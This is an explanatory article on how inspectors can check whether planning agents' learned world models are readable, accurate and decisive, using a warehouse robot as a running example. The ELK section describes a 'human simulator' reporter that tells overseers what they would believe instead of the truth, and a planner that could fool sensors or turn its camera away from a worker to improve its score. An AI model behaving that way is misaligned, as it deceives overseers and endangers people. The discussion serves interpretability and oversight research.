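To predict the second video, the model must somehow represent that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, a network that uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious method is to train it on situations people can judge confidently and hope its answers stay honest in situations they can't.

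This training can produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts what the model represents about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that. If people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and have the same loss. In the tampered-camera case, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

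To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the model and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. The model's graph might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator has to compute the person's variable from the model's. The researchers accept that real networks are messier but doubt this would make an honest reporter any easier to train.

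One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes. A human simulator needs only the actions and the predicted video, so it should ignore much of that state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, so its answers would vary with the state without revealing what the state represents.

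These are worst-case arguments. A counterexample shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it will fail in a particular robot.

### The worker behind the shelf

Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder has learned to detect people from faint shadows that staff don't notice. Engineers want a reporter that answers "Is anyone in the aisle?" They ask staff to label 1,000 video clips from the robot's camera. The staff label 980 clips correctly. In the other 20, a worker is behind a shelf with only her shadow visible, and the staff answer "no".

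A perfect direct translator disagrees with these labels 20 times and a perfect human simulator never does, so training favours the human simulator, which will miss the hidden worker. If the labels come from tracking tags instead, the human simulator makes the 20 errors and training favours the direct translator. Tags help only with facts that engineers can measure independently. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough planner might find actions that fool those too.

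A decoded picture can mislead the inspector even without a dishonest reporter. If she sees an empty aisle in the picture and concludes that nobody is there, she makes the same mistake as the human simulator. If people, or a network trained on their judgements, also score the robot's plans by these pictures, the robot could improve its score by turning its camera away from the worker.

In current planners, a small probe probably can't simulate a person's reasoning about a video. It is more likely to rely on a simple correlation, such as reporting a person whenever it detects a high-visibility jacket. The human simulator is a more realistic concern with a large reporter, such as a language model that describes rollouts in sentences. Engineers can test either kind by placing a dummy behind the shelf so that only its shadow shows. If the robot slows down for the dummy, that suggests the latent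 state represents it. If the readout still reports an empty aisle, it is leaving out something that affects the robot's behaviour.

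## Checking whether the imagined future is accurate

To find out whether an imagined future is accurate, an inspector has to compare rollouts with what really happens under the same actions.

### The test

1. Engineers let the robot act and record its observations and actions.
2. They encode the observation at the start of each recording, along with any history the agent's memory needs.
3. From there they run the dynamics model under the recorded actions, without showing it any later observations.
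4. They encode the later observations and compare each one with the state predicted for that moment.

The inspector should ask for this comparison at several horizons, such as 1, 10 and 30 steps. Errors build up along a rollout, so a model that is accurate after 1 step may be useless after 30. The longest horizon should be at least as long as the rollouts the planner uses.

A raw distance between two vectors means little without a scale. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supply one with *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). They compute it coordinate by coordinate and weight the coordinates by how much they vary, which amounts to

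LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

The sums run over the recordings. After H steps, z_H is the encoded state, ẑ_H is the predicted state, and z̄_H is the average encoded state across all recordings. Suppose the latent state is a single number, four recordings end at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the model predicts 2, 3, 5 and 6. The squared prediction errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average of 4 add up to 20, so the consistency is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. A perfect model scores 100%, one that always predicts the average scores 0%, and one that does worse than that scores below zero. Shrinking all the encoder's vectors doesn't improve the score, because both sums shrink by the same factor.

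The measure suits worlds without chance events. For DreamerV3, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider average 500 sampled rollouts before making the comparison. At the blind corner, where the path is equally likely to be clear or blocked, that average lies halfway between the two outcomes. If all the recordings start from the same spot, even a perfect model would score about 0%. The inspector would do better to check whether about half the sampled rollouts show a blocked path.

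### Two conditions for an accurate world model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set two conditions. The first is that the dynamics agree with the world:

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the true state, f gives the next state when the agent takes action a, r(s) is the latent state that the encoder produces from s, and f̂ is the dynamics model. The first condition is that encoding the state after an action must give the same vector that f̂ predicts from the encoded state before it. The second condition is that the latent state loses no information, so two different states of the world never get the same vector.

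A collapsed model can meet the first condition without the second, since a latent state that never changes is easy to predict. LRC is undefined if the encoded states don't vary at all, but a partially collapsed model can still score very well. If the warehouse robot's encoder kept only the robot's own position, the driving commands would be enough to predict every future latent state. The consistency could then be close to 100% even though the model couldn't represent a person.

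Inspectors therefore need probes as well, at least for the quantities that matter most, such as the distance to the nearest person.

The part at fault can't be identified from a low score alone. In one experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true simulator as the dynamics model and added noise only to the encoder. Consistency collapsed because the rollout amplified small errors in its starting state, even though probes still worked well and the reward could stay high.

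### Three agents on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright and balances it, in CartPole it does the same by moving a cart, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-link arm to a target. They trained some agents on camera images and others on the simulator's true positions and velocities. For the test, they recorded 1,000 episodes per task, each 100 steps long, using random actions chosen to cover a wide range of situations.

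These results are from CartPole. The velocity error is a probe's error as a percentage of the shuffled control's.

| Agent | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.28% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.18% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.81% |
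| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.73% |
| LeWorldModel | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.28% |

In the third row, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as it did with the true state, though its predictions 30 steps ahead were barely more accurate than a constant guess. In the last row, LeWorldModel predicted well but failed the task. Thirty steps is less than a second of simulated time, and swinging the pole up takes longer, so a model can be accurate over 30 steps and still not be good enough to plan the whole movement.

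Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for how agents can earn high reward despite poor rollouts. Agents trained on a reward may learn shortcuts that work for one task, or their policy and value networks may hold predictive information that the dynamics model lacks. Dreamer doesn't need accurate rollouts when it acts because it doesn't simulate then, and TD-MPC2 searches only short sequences. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network to compensate for poor rollouts. Its rewards in the table are also higher than its usual scoring method would give, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scored its plans on decoded positions and angles instead of latent distance.

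They conclude that none of the agents solves its task by modelling the environment accurately. That seems too strong for LeWorldModel trained on the true state, which had nearly perfect rollouts and a good reward on CartPole. The conclusion fits the agents trained on images much better, and a warehouse robot would also be trained on images.

### Why images make prediction harder

With only images as input, consistency on CartPole after 10 steps was 63.8% for DreamerV3, 29.6% for TD-MPC2 and 96.7% for LeWorldModel. One reason for the inconsistency is that a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input from three frames to one, the velocity error rose from 11.45% to 130.61% for TD-MPC2 and from 10.16% to 130.39% for LeWorldModel. Both single-frame errors were worse than the shuffled control.

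They then gave the encoders the true velocities along with the images. With three frames, TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWorldModel's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, although the paper's text describes this as no effect. The drop may be because the velocity reaches Dreamer's posterior but not its prior, which makes the predictions. Better velocities had little effect on reward, with LeWorldModel's rising from 151 to 178.

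An error in estimated velocity causes an error in predicted position that grows over time. If the warehouse robot's estimate of a worker's walking speed is off by half a metre per second, its prediction of her position will be off by a metre after two seconds, even if it located her perfectly at the start.

A second experiment tested whether it matters how the input presents the information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state numbers through up to three layers of fixed, reversible scrambling before they reached the encoder. The scrambling removed no information, but LeWorldModel's consistency and reward both fell as layers were added. It solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. A probe's error in reading positions was about 0.5% of the control's with one layer and above 1.5% with two. Both errors are low, so an inspector who saw only the probe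 results might have thought both models excellent, even though the second failed the task.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested only three agents, and their tasks (Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher) are deterministic with few state variables. They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model. They argue that a model which can't learn accurate dynamics on tasks this simple is unlikely to do so on harder ones, though they don't claim that every latent world model fails in the same way.

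### Actions and conditions the model has rarely met

MuZero's predicted latent states don't have to match its encoded ones, so He et al. compared rewards instead. For a given sequence of actions, they measured the difference between the discounted sum of rewards the model predicted and the sum in the real environment. They tested 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout.

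The error was near zero over short horizons and grew with each further step, even for the actions the agent would take. At each sampled state, He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error grew as the sequences became less likely.

The same weakness limits what planning can achieve. He et al. saved each agent at several points in training and used each saved model to evaluate the policies from the other points. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. Searching longer in a model won't find a good policy if the model gives that policy a poor score.

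They also had MuZero search without its prior, giving every action an equal chance, and replaced the value network with random rollouts to isolate the model's contribution. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with a perfect simulator did. He and colleagues conclude that the prior not only speeds up the search but also keeps it among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. They studied the original MuZero, and versions with additional losses might generalize better.

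When an inspector asks a world model "what if?", her question can take the model outside its training data, just as a planner's free search can. Suppose she wants to know what would have happened if the robot had turned back halfway down the short aisle. If the robot never does that, the model is probably least reliable on the very question she is asking. She should check how often the manoeuvre occurs in the training data. If it is rare, she should have engineers drive the robot through it a few times and run the rollout test on those recordings.

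Familiar actions can also go wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. Tech Times describes a preprint on a testing platform called stable-worldmodel, in which one agent succeeded at Push-T about 51% of the time under normal conditions. That fell to about 12% when the researchers changed the agent's colour and to about 6% when they changed the background. Similarly, a test of the warehouse robot recorded on a bright morning may be a poor guide to its performance on the night shift. In the same preprint, prediction errors for successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, so a low average error did not guarantee a good plan.

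### When training recovers the true state

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask when an encoder is certain to meet the second condition. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related observations, such as nearby video frames, while its regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the overall distribution of vectors toward an isotropic Gaussian.

The theory treats the true state as N numbers, such as positions and speeds. It assumes that these numbers are independent of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each new value depends on the old one plus independent noise. In the central case, each number follows a bell curve and changes according to

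z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where z is the true state, η is fresh bell-shaped noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar successive states are. The camera may scramble the state in a complicated way, as long as the image still determines it.

Under these assumptions, any encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection. The proof relies on nonlinear functions of the state being harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a coordinate that is a linear function of the true state has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. For a purely quadratic coordinate the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81, and for a purely cubic one it is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A coordinate that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.88, so training can always improve such a mixture by removing the quadratic part.

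Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse. Among worlds that satisfy the three assumptions, only those with a Gaussian state have this guarantee. A further theorem covers training that falls slightly short. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the spread of the vectors is off by ε, the mean squared error in the recovered state is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.06, but it rises to about 0.71 if ρ is 0.99 and δ and ε stay the same. When successive states are almost identical, an encoder can do well on the loss without learning much about the state.

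The fourth theorem is that if the encoder recovers the state up to a rotation, and rotations don't change the cost (as when the cost is a distance to the goal), then the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the world.

To see how much the data matter, Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher's arm, whose state is two joint angles. In one condition, they drew the angles from a bell curve with the same spread for both joints, so the data covered the possible poses evenly in every direction. At ρ = 0.99, a linear function of the latent state explained 95% of the variation in the angles, and a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variation in the latent state.

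In the other condition, the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets. The true angles now explained at most 50% of the variation in the latent state, reached with frames eight steps apart. At that spacing, a linear readout recovered 80% of the variation in the shoulder angle and 78% in the wrist angle. With adjacent frames, it recovered 71% for the shoulder and none for the wrist. The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation made the results worse. For instance, the wrist stayed mostly near two positions, and the two joints changed at different rates.

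The guarantee covers only the encoder. LeJEPA has no dynamics model, and Klindt and colleagues say that an agent still has to learn how actions change the state. In their tests, adding a simple predictor barely changed the recovery (0.987 or 0.988, against 0.989 without one), but that predictor took no actions as input. A later paper, *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), extends the theory to models that do take actions and proves that, under its own assumptions, these models can recover individual components of the state.

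The warehouse meets almost none of the theorem's original assumptions. Whether a person is in the aisle is a yes-or-no fact that is true 3% of the time, so its distribution is far from a bell curve, and the robot's recordings come from goal-directed deliveries. An inspector can't rely on the theorem there, but it gives her a good reason to ask how the developer collected the training data.

### Why planning makes errors worse

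A model can be right on average and still be wrong about the plan the robot carries out. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimate for each is off by an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the chosen plan looks about that much better than it is. The figure would be 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million.

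In the warehouse, the short aisle is worth 6.0 and the long one 7.5. Suppose the planner tries 1,000 ways of driving down the short aisle, all worth 6.0, and the errors in its value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its highest estimate will be about 6.0 + 3.2 × 0.5 = 7.6. If it correctly values the long aisle at 7.5, the robot will take the short aisle and drive towards the person.

If the estimates for the long aisle had equally large errors, and the planner tried as many variants there, both aisles would gain the same amount and the robot would still turn. The problem arises when some options have larger errors than the rest. These tend to be the unfamiliar ones, as He and colleagues found, so a planner that searches freely tends to select the actions for which its model is least reliable.

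Real differences in quality between plans make the ranking more reliable early in a search. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. But as the search closes in on a group of similar plans, the true differences shrink and the errors account for more of the ranking. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in DINO-WM on Wall, a simulated task where an agent must reach a goal through a door between two rooms. In the tenth round of the search, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. By the twentieth round, only 44% was.

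They ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round on 148 Wall problems and carried out the planner's current plan after every round. After 11 rounds, 56% of the plans reached the goal. After 30 rounds, the usual number, 39% did, although the predicted distance to the goal had kept falling. After 60 rounds, 28% did.

The model's own predictions barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several measures for telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted distance scored 0.51, and the best measure of how unusual the imagined states were scored 0.56. For all but one of the failed plans, the imagined final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. A decoder would probably have drawn a sharp, realistic picture of the agent at its goal, so checking for the blur that sometimes exposed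 impossible positions in MuZero would not have helped.

The problem on Wall came from the released training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the search found plans that exploited this mistake. The model's error on held-out data still looked normal. An inspector should therefore insist on fresh recordings from the robot itself for the rollout test, because recordings from the developer's dataset may share its faults.

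An inspector can also repeat Tian and colleagues' experiment on any planner that searches in rounds, using a simulator or a closed-off area. About 50 problems are enough for a first look. Among the problems that the planner solves in at least one round, she calculates the percentage that its final plan fails to solve. The rate was 52% on Wall. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had rates from 14% to 68%, including LeWorldModel on Reacher at 47%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less. So model exploitation is common in these systems, but she can't assume that a particular planner has this problem.

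### Remedies and their limits

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall:

| Planner on Wall | Final plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Penalty for actions that don't match the imagined states | 76% |
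| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

Limiting the actions is the simplest remedy, but it reduced success on two other tasks. Even ordinary actions can combine into a sequence that the model predicts badly. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimizing only the final latent distance does not keep a planner near the actions or rollouts in its training data.

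An *ensemble* is a group of world models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, so engineers can treat the differences as a sign of uncertainty and subtract a measure of them from the score. Suppose five models score the short aisle at 9.0, 8.5, 8.0, 6.5 and 6.0. The average is 7.6, slightly higher than the long aisle's 7.5, but subtracting the standard deviation of about 1.2 leaves 6.4. If the scores for the long aisle are all within 0.1 of their average, its adjusted score is at least 7.4, so the robot takes the long aisle. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same faulty labels. A large penalty also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar actions that are safe.

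The fifth row of the table is Tian and colleagues' own method, the *round-trip check*. A small network takes two successive imagined states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. The planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimate. DINO-WM predicts one state for every five actions, and many combinations of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only their sum. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. On planners that rarely lost a solved problem, it brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. The check also can't detect anything missing from the imagined states, so if the encoder doesn't represent people, a plan that drives the robot into someone can still pass.

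Short rollouts give errors less time to build up, but they may end before anything important happens. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), an agent that saw only the first observation and then planned from its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes with 5-step rollouts and 36% with 30-step rollouts. Letting it observe and replan after every action raised the 5-step figure only to 30%, because the planner still had to compare a short imagined path with a distant goal. A value network can estimate the value of what happens after the rollout ends, but the planner can then exploit errors in those estimates.

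A planner can choose a bad plan even when its world model is accurate. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned dynamics with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse, because its search failed to find good plans. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes a way to identify such cases, borrowed from machine translation, where researchers check how a model scores a correct translation that it didn't produce. An inspector can do the same with a route that a person has driven safely. She runs the route's actions through the world model and compares the score with that of the robot's chosen plan. If the safe route scores better, the search missed it. If it scores worse, either the predictions or the scoring is at fault, and a rollout test on both routes can show whether it was the predictions.

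## Checking whether the imagined future determined the action

A rollout can be readable and accurate and still not be the reason for what the robot did. Because MuZero's prior learns from earlier searches, a new search may only return the action that the prior already rated highest. To find out whether the search affected the action, an inspector needs engineers to change the search and see whether the action changes too.

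### How to run the tests

Engineers can first remove the search by reloading the saved observation and weights and letting the robot choose from the prior alone. If it still turns, this choice didn't need the search. They can also shorten the search to 50 simulations, then 10, then 1, or limit how many steps ahead it goes.

Next, they alter one imagined outcome and run the search again. The simplest way is to overwrite a number, such as the predicted reward for the second half of the short aisle. They can also shift the imagined latent state along the direction that a probe associates with a person, so that the reward and value predictions change too. But the shifted vector may be unlike anything in the training data, and the robot may change its action for that reason alone. Engineers should therefore try random shifts of the same size for comparison.

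Finally, the inspector can compare the prior's top-ranked action with the final choice across the whole log, without rerunning anything. Suppose they differ in 40 of 1,000 decisions. Once she has ruled out random draws as the cause, she knows that the search changed the choice in those 40. She needs the edits to interpret the other 960, because the search might have changed those choices too if the predictions had been bad.

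In all these tests, engineers should keep the random noise the same and compare action probabilities, since a single action may be due to chance.

With its search removed, TD-MPC2 acts from its policy network. Most goal-matching planners have no policy network, so they can't choose an action without the search. For these planners, the informative test is to edit the goal or the predicted states. Dreamer runs no rollouts when it acts, so it has no search to remove.

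### Visit counts before and after an edit

In the five-simulation search at the junction, "ahead" received two visits and "turn" received three. The network's prior probabilities were 0.52 for "ahead" and 0.48 for "turn", so the search reversed their order.

Suppose engineers now change the predicted reward for the second half of the short aisle from −3.5 to −0.5, as if nobody were standing there. Assume also that the search always continues ahead inside an aisle. The second simulation returns 9.0 instead of 6.0, which raises the average for "ahead" to 8.5. In the third simulation, "ahead" scores 1.08 and "turn" 1.04, so the search enters the short aisle again. It tries "turn" in the last two simulations. The search has now tried "ahead" three times and "turn" twice, so the robot goes ahead.

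Engineers should also make the chosen route look worse. If they restore the original −3.5 and lower the predicted reward for the second half of the long aisle by 3 points, the fourth simulation returns 4.5 instead of 7.5. The fifth therefore goes back to the short aisle, and "ahead" again wins by three visits to two.

Now take another robot with the same world model but a prior of 0.10 for "ahead" and 0.90 for "turn". These are the visits to "ahead" and "turn" for both robots:

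| Prior for "ahead" and "turn" | Original search | Short aisle made safe | Long aisle made dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |

Both robots turn in the original search, but only the first one's choice depends on its predictions. The second robot wouldn't simulate the short aisle until its 32nd simulation. It also keeps turning when its rollouts predict danger in the long aisle, which is the more worrying result. Predictions affect the choice more in a longer search, so engineers have to run these tests with the same number of simulations the robot uses at work.

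### MuZero with its search removed

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed MuZero's search on eight tasks. MuZero normally searches for three purposes: to compute the targets that train its prior, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions after training. The researchers trained versions that used the search for only some of these. They scored them on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. None of the versions in this table searches after training:

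| Task | Search for training targets only | Search for gathering experience only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
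| Go, 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that searched only to compute its training targets, and only one step ahead, had a median score of 46.7. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came during training. Removing the search after training lowered scores only slightly on most tasks, but the score on Acrobot fell by two thirds. In Go, the share of games won against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%.

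These are averages over whole episodes, so they can't show whether the search determined a particular action. A warehouse robot's average reward might barely change if its search were removed, even if the robot depends on the search at the one junction in a thousand where a person is in the way.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training and measured how good the resulting prior was. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, made no detectable difference in Cheetah, Humanoid and Hero, and hurt performance in Minipacman. The correlation between depth and reward ranged from 0.96 in Go to −0.88 in Minipacman. An inspector who finds 20-step rollouts in a log therefore shouldn't assume that the later steps mattered. To check, she can ask engineers to cut the tree off after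 two steps and see whether the action changes.

There is only weak evidence that search matters most in unfamiliar surroundings, where trained habits fit badly. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that.

If an inspector switches off a robot's prior to see how it acts on rollouts alone, absurd behavior doesn't show that the rollouts were irrelevant in normal use. Hamrick and colleagues tried something similar with breadth-first search, which works through every action in turn, ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the true simulator. They suspect that the value network makes larger errors on actions the agent rarely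 takes.

### Plans inside a network with no world model

The policy network that remains after the search is removed may still do some planning. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. An agent called DRC plays it well without an explicit world model, using a recurrent network that typically runs its three layers three times before each move.

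*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts a model-free agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when choosing its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square, yet it was far more accurate than a probe given the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate, as they would if a search were still running. The probes also showed the agent dropping routes that turned out to be blocked.

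To test whether these plans affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
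|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's route about 30% of the time, so an inspector shouldn't accept an intervention result without a random-vector control.

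Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan representation that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. An inspector who saw a robot pace like this might reasonably suspect hidden planning.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the network without using probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its numbers in channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels they examined, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some of the network's weights extend the paths marked by these numbers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers,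 which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers then erased what the 59 channels carried over from one step to the next, so that the network could still react to the board but couldn't remember a plan in those channels. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

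The researchers also compared how often editing the channels and editing along a probe's direction made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. For channels that represent the agent's own path, the channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and the probe edits 20.7%. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that only happen to correlate with the plan. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a plan is irrelevant, since an inspector who had tried only the probe might have concluded that the plan hardly mattered.

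Taufeeque and colleagues regard the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Its goal is harmless but differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the numbers in the plan don't measure a path's length. The agent chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Someone looking inside the network for a stored step penalty would not find one, although the agent behaves as if it had one.

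### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban agents are small research systems. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that people use in practice, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search like MuZero's. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

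The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not. They then used *activation patching*, which involved running the network on a puzzle and on an almost identical board where a small change affects which move is best. They copied the internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less probable the correct move became.

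The square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Patching that square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from patching an ordinary square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that passes information from the landing square of this later move to the landing square of the immediate move. Setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy.

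Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, and they don't claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from Leela's first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

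A network can look ahead without the result determining its action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead failed or something overrode it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. So an inspector can ask whether look-ahead determined the action inside the policy network, as well as in MuZero's search.

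### What the theorems offer an inspector

Some theorems suggest that a capable agent must contain a world model whether or not its designers gave it one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, and provides algorithms for extracting the model from the agent's policy. Suppose that, for every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The extracted probability P̂ of any transition then differs from the true probability P by at most

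√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The extraction resembles inferring someone's beliefs from the bets they accept. Engineers could let the robot choose between two goals, such as meeting a person on at most k of its next 100 trips or on more than k. The k at which it switches from one goal to the other shows how often it expects to meet someone.

The bound is loose for rare events. If the true probability of contact is 3%, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error can reach 2.5 percentage points, so the extracted figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%. That range includes 1.5%, the probability at which the robot's choice of aisle changes. Guaranteeing an error below 1.5 points would require an agent that can handle goals with 289 sub-goals. There is no guarantee when n = 1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents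 that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that training a value-based agent on a rich enough set of reward functions gives it an implicit world model. Their proof starts from the agent's *Q-values*, its estimates of the total reward that follows each action. At the blind corner, for example, if a clear path is worth 10, a blocked one is worth 4, and the robot estimates 7 for driving on, then it must be treating the two as equally likely, because 10p + 4(1 − p) = 7 only when p, the probability of a clear path, is 0.5. With three possible outcomes, one such equation isn't enough, and engineers also need the robot's estimates for a second goal that values the outcomes differently. They need more goals as the number of outcomes grows.

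A warehouse robot trained only to deliver parcels satisfies neither theorem's conditions. Even for a general agent, an extracted model doesn't show that the agent simulated anything before it acted. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would also meet the conditions of *General agents contain world models*, without simulating any futures.

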